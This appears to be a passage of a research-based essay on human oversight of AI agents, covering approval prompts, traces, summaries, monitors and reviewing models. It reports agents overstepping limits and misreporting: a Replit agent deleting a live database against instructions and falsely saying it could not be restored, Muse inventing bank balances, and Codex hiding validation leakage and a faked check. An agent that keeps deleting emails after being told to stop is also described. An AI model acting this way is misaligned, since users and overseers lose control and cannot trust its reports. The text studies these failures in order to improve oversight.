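Another 35 participants began by setting rules. For spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant made a request. They then approved 67 percent of the overreaching requests, compared with 40 percent in the group that was asked about every action.

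The group that wrote rules stopped only about 40 percent of the overreach, even counting everything its "never" rules blocked. So the gap didn't arise just because the strictest people chose "never" and left the more lenient ones to answer the prompts. Yan added some of the group's members later without random assignment, but found a similar gap among those assigned at random. The experiment doesn't show what caused the gap, but people who had just written rules may have felt that they had already done their checking.

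Before the task, some participants had told Yan that the assistant should never take certain actions. When the assistant later asked those in the rule-setting group for permission to take those actions, they agreed in 24 of 56 cases. Participants also reported a high sense of control under every arrangement, so their reports did not help distinguish one arrangement from another. But no real money or messages were at stake, and participants might have held to their earlier answers if their own bank accounts had been involved.

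### Prompts in daily work

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one proposal in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on some requests.

A rejected plan doesn't necessarily mean the developer caught a mistake, though. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers described planning as a negotiation over several rounds, in which they ask why the agent proposed two components or tell it which approach to take. They often reject a plan just to continue that discussion. A permission prompt gives them much less to discuss, and it arrives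 when they want the work to go on.

Asking users to approve every action can lead them to turn off the prompts entirely. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue. It describes a safer alternative, a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, but users have to configure it for each new capability.

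Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle these requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These self-reports may overstate how careful people are, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

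One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure rather than preference. Any product that learns permissions from past clicks could therefore wrongly treat a month of tired approvals as evidence that the user wants the agent to stop asking.

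Their interviews also cast doubt on whether users can really refuse. One developer turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while it stopped asking but carried on with the work, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Users often want an agent to find another way. But a user who clicks "deny" when an agent asks to open her password file may be refusing access to only that file, or she may want the agent to do nothing that requires her password, and the button gives her no way to specify which.

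### Approving less and interrupting more

Instead of approving each step, a user can let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that programmers do this more often as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

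Anthropic argues that experienced users still exercise oversight but do it differently. A beginner who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so she seldom needs to interrupt. A more experienced user lets routine steps pass and interrupts when she sees a problem. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and beginners may approve each step mainly because that is the product's default.

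Many interruptions also have little to do with catching a harmful action. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them, and in about a third, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much. Some users had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

A count of interruptions can't show whether oversight has improved, because it leaves out the errors nobody interrupted. Suppose 6 of a beginner's 100 turns go wrong and she stops 5 of them. Later she takes on harder work, where 20 of 100 turns go wrong and she stops 9. She now interrupts almost twice as often, but the share of bad turns she catches has fallen from 83 to 45 percent. Anthropic's data are compatible with either this kind of decline or a real improvement.

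Evidence is mixed on whether developers watch agents work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents as they work, but 40 percent said they let them run with little monitoring. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents live. They gave agents small tasks, so it was easy to wait and check the result. Some found that correcting an agent halfway didn't work well, so they stopped it, rewrote the instruction and started again.

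This approach suits software unusually well, as Anthropic points out, because a programmer can test and compare the results before releasing them. She can also follow the typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. When a personal agent works with the app closed, its user has nothing to interrupt, so a drop in approvals is more likely to be a loss of oversight.

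Users also need a reliable way to interrupt an agent. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking, and it didn't stop when she told it to. A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access to its tools, not just send the model another message.

### What asking is worth when users approve too readily

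Horvitz's rule for when software should act can show how much careless approval matters. For the client letter (*p* = 0.9, *b* = 1, *c* = 19, *k* = 0.1), asking was worth 0.8, doing nothing 0 and sending the letter unasked −1.0. But the 0.8 is correct only if the user stops every unwanted letter.

Suppose instead that she stops a share *s* of the unwanted letters and approves all the wanted ones. With the same symbols as before, asking is then worth

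*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*) × *c* − *k*.

If *s* is 0.136, this comes to 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 19 − 0.1, or about −0.84. Asking is still slightly better than sending the letter without asking, but much worse than not sending it.

| Share of unwanted letters the user stops | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| All | 0.80 |
| 59.6 percent, as in Yan's group that approved every action | 0.03 |
| 13.6 percent, as among Anthropic's testers | −0.84 |
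| 5 percent, as among testers after 50 or more prompts | −1.005 |
| None | −1.10 |

If the user stops only 5 percent of the unwanted letters, the prompt is slightly worse than no prompt, because the interruption outweighs the few mistakes it prevents. Asking is better than doing nothing only if she stops at least 58 percent, so at 59.6 percent it barely breaks even. Yan's participants also refused about 6 percent of the actions they should have approved. If the user refused wanted letters at that rate, the value of asking at 59.6 percent would fall just below zero.

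The rates in the table are only illustrations, since they come from shell commands and a simulated day. A lawyer reading a letter to her own client may well do better than either group, though she may do worse on the fortieth letter of the week. Whatever the exact rate, asking is the best choice over a narrower range when the user misses some unwanted letters. With a perfect user, the agent should ask whenever it is between 10 and 99.5 percent sure the letter is wanted. With a user who stops 13.6 percent of unwanted letters, it should ask only when it is between about 94.8 and 96.1 percent sure. Below that range, it should leave the letter as a draft.

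### Fewer prompts, plans, delays and undo

Showing fewer approval prompts saves people effort, but two results give little reason to expect that it will, by itself, make them read the remaining prompts more carefully. Even early in a session, when fatigue should matter least, about five in six of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. In Yan's experiment, the participants who set rules saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved more of the overreach they were asked about.

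Which prompts remain matters more. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated, relying on Claude's judgement, that 0.8 percent were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day and asked only before irreversible ones would ask about four times. But almost half the actions in the sample were software engineering, and an agent that writes to people and books restaurants presumably takes irreversible actions more often.

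In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where to put checks in a long task. In an initial study, seven of the eight people who tried existing agents disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. When participants found an error, they usually went through the record from the beginning to find the step that had gone wrong, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. If an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of 30, it has to redo 27 steps if the user finds the mistake at the end, but only 7 if the user finds it at a check after step 10. But every check takes time, so the researchers built a model that places checks where the expected total time is lowest.

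In the main experiment, 48 people worked both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.5 percent less time with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. This is good evidence for using a few checks instead of one at the end. But the model schedules checks to minimise time, not harm. Redoing a step does not help if that step sent an email to a client. To prevent harm, a check has to come immediately before any step that cannot be undone, even if the model would schedule it elsewhere.

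Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, made while changing course is still easy. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent planned each task, then carried out the plan step by step in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Taking part helped people fix poor plans and errors in execution, which could improve the agent's work. It did not help them trust the agent when it was right and distrust it when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled participants.

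But involvement was mentally demanding and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse. A product that requires everyone to approve every plan would therefore improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others.

A sound plan can also make users wrongly confident in the work that follows. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, and reviewed the plan instead of the work. Robb might have approved a plan to "answer buyers and arrange pickup" without hesitation. The plan would have protected him only if it had specified that each buyer would receive his address, and if the software had then prevented the agent from departing from the plan.

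A delay lets the action go ahead unless the user objects in time. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, but hasn't tested it. The countdown saves a click for a user who is watching, but it protects a user who isn't watching no better than an agent that never asks. A longer delay may be more useful because new information can arrive in the meantime. If Muse held a chaperone sign-up until the evening, the school's email about the new date might reach the parent before the sign-up went through.

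Undo requires less foresight from the user than any of these, because she can judge what has happened instead of imagining what might. But she has to notice the mistake in time, and whether she can reverse it depends on details that a prompt seldom shows. A request to delete a file can look the same whether the file is easy to restore from a backup or will be gone for good. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether the user can reverse an action and how, with stronger warnings when she can't.

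Makers can also make more actions reversible, for example by having an agent move a file to a recycling folder instead of erasing it. A sent letter can't be recalled, so letters to clients are one of the few cases where a prompt is worth the interruption. The prompt's wording still matters. "Send this letter?" encourages a quick yes, while "This letter offers a 15 percent discount, and the client's file mentions none" gives the user something to check. Similarly, the programmers who tested a particular risk were the ones who found hidden flaws. But software can write the second kind of prompt only for discrepancies it has detected.

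## When the agent reports on its own work

After an agent acts, its user usually learns what happened from the agent itself. It tells her that it sent the letter, the client accepted the price, and nothing else in the mailbox needs her attention. An employer who hears this from a human assistant will eventually run into the client or open the mail herself, but an agent's user may do neither, because the agent also reads the replies. If the client writes back to complain about the letter, the agent decides whether to include the complaint in the next morning's briefing.

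She therefore depends on the system she is overseeing for the outcome of a task, and often for the data behind it. Its report can mislead her in four ways:

- A **false statement** reports something that isn't so, for example that the agent sent a letter that is still in the drafts folder.
- An **omission** leaves out something she needed to know, such as the client's second email, even if everything else in the report is true.
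- An **unstated assumption** settles a question she never answered. The agent quotes a price without tax, and she takes it to include tax.
- A **mismatched explanation** gives reasons or methods that differ from what the agent did. By Meta's account, Muse gave Jason Aten one when it said that it had seen his notifications.

A user can expose an agent's false statement about a draft by looking in the drafts folder. If the agent leaves something out, she has nothing to look up, and she will notice an assumption only if she knows that the question had more than one answer. Asking the model to explain itself again only gets her more text from the same source, so to check an explanation she needs a record that ordinary software made while the agent worked.

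### A lost database and two bank balances

Replit makes a coding agent that builds and runs apps. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for software companies, was building an app with it and had told it to make no further changes. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, and then told him that he couldn't restore it. He tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate live databases from the ones the agent uses for development. That should prevent similar deletions, but it doesn't address the false report. A user who believed it would have started rebuilding the database by hand, and the loss could have become permanent.

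Muse's false messages are harder to interpret. A Meta employee who used it to check the weather and tides for fishing received an extra line that began "BTW, two bank updates", according to the November Reuters report in The Straits Times. The message listed balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared the figures were somebody else's. Other employees reported messages about orders they hadn't placed and a childcare request they hadn't made. Muse also made up prices for things people bought, which cost them money.

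Meta said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or things the model had made up, and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse had invented the balances or taken them from other users. In late September, a member of Meta's Muse team had described a similar report as a temporary glitch that was resolved the same day, but the fishing enthusiast got his bank update more than a month later.

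If Meta is right, nobody's bank details leaked, but users have more reason to distrust Muse's answers. The employee noticed the false balances because he had no bank connected. If he had connected one, he might have believed a figure like $2,722.58 and relied on it to pay a bill.

### Four conditions for a useful trace

The usual remedy is to show users a trace, a record of the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots. The trace is meant to let users oversee the work by showing them every step. They can do so only if it is complete and true, they can read it in the time they have, and they know what a correct result would be.

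In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how well traces work in practice. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an experimental agent interface from Microsoft Research. The interface shows the agent's plan, a line of text for every action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser and screenshots linked to the steps.

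In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could change the plan, take over the browser and try again, so the errors below are joint failures of the participant and the agent. The counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a local restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
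| Work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 10 of 12 |

The one failed pizza order shows what happens when a trace is false. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Anyone who opened the cart would have seen the mistake, but nothing in the log gave a reason to.

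With the recipes, the agent usually went wrong by not scrolling down to the appetiser section, although the section's heading was on the screen. A trace can be accurate about every page the agent opened and still leave out the recipes it never reached. The user can notice the gap only if she knows the website or checks it herself.

The aquarium task was hardest because participants didn't know the right answer. The family had two adults, a child of five and a child of two, and planned four visits a year. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the correct figure. Ticket prices also changed from day to day, so the correct answer depended on which prices the user chose to count. The three participants who noticed this wanted three different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend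 prices only.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, so it left unticked the box for the aquarium's cheaper resident price. On the website of a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. Its assumption therefore depended on the layout of the page. Only two participants noticed the aquarium assumption. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. For everyone else, the trace would have included a screenshot of the empty box, but they would have needed to know that the box mattered.

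Nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, plans or screenshots were too long, repetitive or hard to connect with anything meaningful. Some looked only at the final answer, or checked further only if it seemed odd. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". This resembles the automation bias that Skitka's students showed.

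Reading the full record of an agent's work would often take longer than doing the task. In one set of 100 real programming sessions that other researchers collected, the record averaged about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 40,000 words at three words to four tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about two hours and 40 minutes to read that much, and much of it would be code.

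### Shorter summaries

A summary takes less time to read, but whoever writes it has to decide what to leave out. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three designs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text explained the answer, with citations linking its claims to screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, ticked each requirement the agent had met, and then listed the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium task, one assumption would be that the family brings no guests.

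The 12 participants, eight of whom had also been in the first study, looked at finished tasks and decided whether each answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from what they saw. When the agent's answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart (9 of 23 judgements), 52 percent with citations (12 of 23) and 65 percent with the specification (15 of 23). Each design had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones.

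The participants' explanations are better evidence against the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But any step in a sensible sequence can contain a mistake. A flowchart of the pizza order would show the same box for adding items to the cart whether the cart held two items or three.

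The specification avoids some of this because it starts from the result. One participant liked that it was the only design that showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the others seemed confident without reason. But it took people longest, nearly nine minutes a task compared with six and a half for the others. Some felt lost without an account of what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often.

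The third study tested a new interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant passage and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether it had, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this interface and four with a version of the original interface. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

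The paper gives percentages and averages, from which the counts in this table follow:

| | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted as correct | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |

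People found errors about 15 percent faster with the redesigned interface, but they didn't find more of them. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants twice rejected a correct answer with the original interface and never did with the redesign.

The change in confidence may matter more than the time saved. With the original interface, people felt noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a user could have rechecked whatever she felt unsure about. With the redesign, that difference disappeared, and people were slightly more confident in the wrong answers than in the right ones. Each of those averages comes from only 11 judgements, and the statistical range for the rise in confidence runs from almost nothing to a very large effect. The gain in speed is even less certain, because its range includes no gain.

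Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks misled readers. The researchers had prepared the annotations by hand and deliberately based them on the agent's account, so the interface showed a tick even when the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement. The tick looked like the result of a check, but nobody had checked the claim. The same design would have put a tick next to "three items in the cart" in the pizza order.

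A product could avoid this by showing a tick only when software has checked the result against a source other than the agent's report, such as the shop's own cart page. That would work for carts and calendars but would be much harder for claims such as "searched all the relevant websites", which worried participants in the third study. One said they could check whether particular facts were right but had to trust that the search was complete.

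The participants in these studies had used agents before and worked in technology, so the public might do worse. Many of them redid the tasks themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

### Choices that the agent made and did not mention

An agent often has to make decisions that its instructions leave open. Most of these don't matter to the user, and a report that listed them all would be unreadable. A useful report would list only the few that could change her conclusion.

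In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give five examples from research tasks they ran with Codex. In one, Codex had to improve a program that sorts items into categories. Codex added 80 training examples, and accuracy on the validation data, which is set aside for testing, rose from 71.7 to 75 percent. But eight of the new examples were slightly altered copies of validation data, so the program had in effect been trained on part of the test. Codex reported the improvement without mentioning the copies.

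In another case, Codex had to check that a program could reach an outside service. All four checks passed and Codex reported success, but the program had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. The figures in both reports were true, as the accuracy was 75 percent and the four checks did pass. A user who verified only those figures would have confirmed a misleading conclusion.

In a third case, Codex had to pick the best setting for a classifier without knowing whether the user cared more about accuracy or recall, the share of relevant items that the classifier finds. It chose the setting with higher accuracy, which cut recall from 100 to 33 percent. It did explain its assumption, but too late, in its final message. With an added review procedure, it asked the user first. Sun and colleagues ran each case once with the procedure and once without it, and they chose cases with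 a known problem, so the examples don't show how common such choices are.

Their larger experiment tested whether AI models can find these choices for the user. Such a model, which they call a monitor, reads the record or the finished program and points out what the user should verify. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each. They tested eight models on it, first with the raw material and then with a version that groups related evidence, for instance by putting each request together with the actions and replies that followed. Scores run from 0 to 1.

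| What the monitor has to find | Raw material | Grouped evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The choice to which a real user objected later in the session | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| Five changes to documented behaviour that the program's tests don't catch | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| Behaviour that the requirements never mention | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |

The first row is closest to what an agent's user faces. The researchers cut off each session just before the user objected, and asked the model which of the agent's decisions most needed her confirmation. In one session, the agent's cleanup step risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. The best models scored only about half the available points.

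Sun and colleagues then examined the failures of three models that had worked with the grouped evidence. In every failure on these sessions, the model had received the relevant events but didn't recognise that they mattered. This is a serious problem for the argument that showing every step is enough, because even models, which don't get bored, missed important events in a complete record. Models also did worse on longer sessions. With the raw material, three models pointed to a correct piece of evidence in about 67 percent of the shortest sessions and 42 percent of the longest.

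The score may be somewhat harsh because it uses the user's objection as the right answer. A session can contain several questionable decisions, and a model that named a different one would lose points. Two other AI models did most of the grading. They largely agreed on which monitors were better but often differed in how many points they gave.

A monitor can also catch every important choice by raising the alarm constantly. In a separate test, half the sessions contained a choice the user should hear about. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the raw record, raised an alarm in 90 percent of those sessions and 88 percent of the others, so its alarms carried almost no information. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, did better with grouped evidence, raising an alarm in 54 percent of the sessions with such a choice and 16 percent of those without, but it still missed nearly half of the sessions it should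 have caught.

The benchmark covers software and was built to contain important choices, so it can't show how often agents leave such choices out of their reports. It does suggest asking an agent which of its decisions could change the result, and what the result would be otherwise. That is closer to what a user needs than the long record produced by asking for everything the agent did. In the aquarium task, a good reply would give the saving for residents and for non-residents, though the user would still depend on the agent to realise that residency mattered.

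### Watching the browser

Unlike a written report, a view of the agent's browser shows the page that the shop or airline sent, so the model can't misdescribe it. The log described the pizza order incorrectly, but the screen showed the correct order.

Some products, including Muse, offer this view and others don't. Even products from the same company differ. In August 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, a built-in browser. It opens in a side panel where users can watch Claude work while they do other things, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* (2026). Tom's Guide reported that Duet, which Anthropic previewed less than two months later, launched without such a view.

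There is a reasonable case for leaving out the live view, since Duet is meant to work while its user is busy or asleep and not watching the browser. Eight of the 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study said they wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and review the work afterwards. Watching helps mainly by luck, as it did for the participant who happened to see the aquarium assumption.

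Duet's users need some evidence of the agent's work to review, such as a recording. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, the app has a tab for tasks in progress, sends a message when it finishes something, and lets only the user mark a task as complete. The last rule sensibly stops the agent from closing a task that may not be done. But if the user has only the agent's message to go on, marking the task complete shows only that she has read the message.

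A few screenshots would help a lot in checking an agent's report. For a purchase, software could save the shop's confirmation page as soon as it appears and attach it to the agent's message. The user could then compare the item, date and total with her request in a few seconds. A recording of the entire session would be more complete, but few people would watch it, and the participant with the pizza didn't look at a cart already on the screen.

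Records held by somebody else are useful for the same reason. The user can check her account with the shop, her sent mail or her bank statement. A confirmation email is less dependable than it used to be, because the agent sorts the mailbox it arrives in.

### The messages nobody sees

Users may depend most on the agent's report when it sorts their email. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) describes having Muse, Dots and Duet each summarise his inbox every morning, and building a page in Muse that lists the emails he needs to answer. He rejects every reply the agents draft, because he wants to know what goes out in his name. At first he also checked the inbox himself, but after a few months he had largely stopped, because the agents were good at recognising what mattered. He now excuses unanswered emails by saying that his agent didn't flag them.

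He is careful about what the agents write but relaxed about what they leave out, probably because he can see a bad draft. When he also checked the inbox, he got some evidence of what was missing. Since then, he has usually noticed when an agent includes a trivial message in the summary, but he learns that it left out an important one only if the sender writes again or something goes wrong. An agent could therefore seem to improve just by leaving out more messages, since its summaries would contain fewer trivial ones.

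Anthropic knows that Duet's triage is imperfect. Besides misjudging urgency, Duet can miss updates between its checks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*. Anthropic is still testing Duet's judgement about when to message people, and Engadget reports that users will be able to set how often it does so and on which subjects. These settings control how much a user sees but don't show her what she has missed.

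She can find out by looking at a random sample of the messages that the agent left out. Suppose 1 percent of them mattered. Each message she opens has a 99 percent chance of being unimportant, so the probability that *n* messages reveal at least one that mattered is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If one hidden message in 100 mattered, checking 20 would give her about an 18 percent chance of finding one that did. She would most likely find none and conclude that the agent was doing well. She would need to check about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. As with the client letters, a small clean sample is weak evidence. Even if one hidden message in eight mattered, she would find none in a sample of 20 about 7 percent of the time.

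Whether 1 percent is acceptable depends on her mail. If the agent hides 300 messages a week, she misses three each week that mattered. One might be a sale at a shop she likes, and another the school's new date for the trip.

If she reads only the sender and subject, at four seconds per message, she can check 300 messages in 20 minutes. She could do that once a month, but doing it every day would mean taking back the job she gave the agent. She would also miss some messages. The school might announce the new date under the subject "Re: Thursday", which looks like part of a conversation she has already dealt with.

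She can do better by first checking the messages most likely to matter. Suppose people and organisations she has written to before sent 5 percent of the hidden messages but half of those that mattered. One in ten of their hidden messages then mattered, so checking 20 at random would give her an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that did. Checking 29 would raise that to 95 percent. This sample excludes strangers, so she would still need some random checks to catch a first email from a new client.

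Someone who uses several agents, as Siegler does, can also compare their lists of important messages. Say Duet flags 20 messages and Muse flags 18, with 15 on both lists. Duet has found 15 of Muse's 18, or five in six. If it found the same share of all the important messages, there were 24 in total. The two lists together contain 23, so about one important message is probably missing from both. This estimate assumes that the agents miss messages independently, which is doubtful for systems that work in similar ways. If both mistake the school's emails for newsletters, comparing their lists won't reveal the error.

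## Handing the review to a second AI

A user with lists from two agents still has to compare them herself. Makers now offer a check that she doesn't have to do herself. A reviewing model allows an agent's proposed actions, blocks them or passes them to the user. This model, the second AI system that Anthropic compared with its testers, takes over work that people used to do through approval prompts.

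Suppose a user asks her agent to clear old files out of a folder she shares with colleagues. Four kinds of safeguard might apply:

- A **fixed rule**, such as "never delete anything from this folder", gives the same answer whenever its conditions hold. It is easy to predict, but it fails in cases its author didn't foresee, which may be how store credit bought Benning a bikini.
- A **sandbox** limits what the agent can reach. An agent confined to one folder can't damage the others, but it can still empty that one.
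- The **agent's own caution** comes from its training, which may lead it to ask before deleting. If it has misunderstood which files are old, the same misunderstanding may keep it from asking.
- A **reviewing model** judges the action in context. It can allow the agent to delete a draft that the agent made a minute ago and block it from deleting a colleague's. It can also get either decision wrong.

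Most products combine several of these.

### Auto mode, Auto-review and Sentinel

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a reviewing model in March 2026 as an alternative to switching permission checks off. In that design, fixed rules allowed the agent to read and search files, and to edit files inside the project, where version control kept earlier copies. The reviewing model checked everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage gave a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and its second stage reasoned at more length about anything the first had flagged.

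For example, a user might say "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in her code). If the agent starts deleting the copies on a shared server, auto mode should block the deletion, because she may have meant only the copies on her own machine. The agent then has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic designed the reviewing model never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to take one of them must leave auto mode or do it herself.

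Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that auto mode became Claude Code's default on 14 August 2026. The change covered new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, and users could switch back. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic's published test results cover only Claude Code.

OpenAI's version for Codex is Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate Codex agent approves or refuses its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so people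 answered three questions instead of 720.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex also stops after the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer may refuse again. Requests to operate another app through the screen still go directly to the user.

Meta's Sentinel stands between Muse and the internet. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta built Muse assuming that the agent may be under attack, and Muse can't override Sentinel. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises an action and asks the user if it finds none.

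That sounds more like a fixed rule than a model's judgement. But Meta calls Sentinel an agent, and Muse's default setting is to "ask for some actions". Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* points out that a user who keeps that setting has to trust Meta's AI to tell which actions are low risk. Sentinel probably uses both rules and models. One rule is that every purchase will need approval, as Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) promises. For other tasks, the user can let Muse act without asking.

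### The argument for delegating review

The case for handing review to a model rests on five claims:

1. People miss most harmful actions when they answer approval prompts.
2. A reviewing model misses fewer.
3. Its mistakes don't coincide with the agent's.
4. It looks for the harms that users care about.
5. Somebody will notice when it fails.

If all five are true, a user is safer when a model does the reviewing. The makers' published figures mostly concern the first two.

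### Whether a model catches more than people do

The first claim holds for Anthropic's testers but not for the people in Yan's experiment, who stopped more than half of the overreach. Whether it holds therefore depends on the kind of prompt.

The makers report these miss rates for their reviewing models:

| Test | Harmful actions the model allowed |
|---|---|
| Auto mode, the dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 11 percent of 1,053 |
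| Auto mode, actions from real sessions at Anthropic that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17 percent of 52 |
| Auto mode, invented attempts to leak data | 5.7 percent of 1,000 |
| Auto-review, invented cases of a Codex agent overstepping | 9.7 percent |

Anthropic calls the 17 percent "the honest number", because in those cases an agent really had tried to do something dangerous. That is about nine misses, and with a sample this small the true rate could be roughly 9 to 30 percent. The sample also can't show whether people would have done better, because Anthropic collected it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. Some of the nine may therefore be actions that a person stopped and the model would have let through. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a user who reviews every action carefully.

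The miss rate is partly a commercial choice. Auto mode's first stage alone missed 6.6 percent of the real cases and needlessly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage reduced the needless blocks to 0.4 percent of ordinary actions but raised the miss rate to 17 percent.

OpenAI made a similar choice for a model that reviews code, accepting somewhat more missed problems because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. The reasoning is sound, since a reviewer gives no protection once users switch it off. But the choice also means that a successful product will probably let through some harmful actions that its maker knows how to block.

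Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that allow the company to use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

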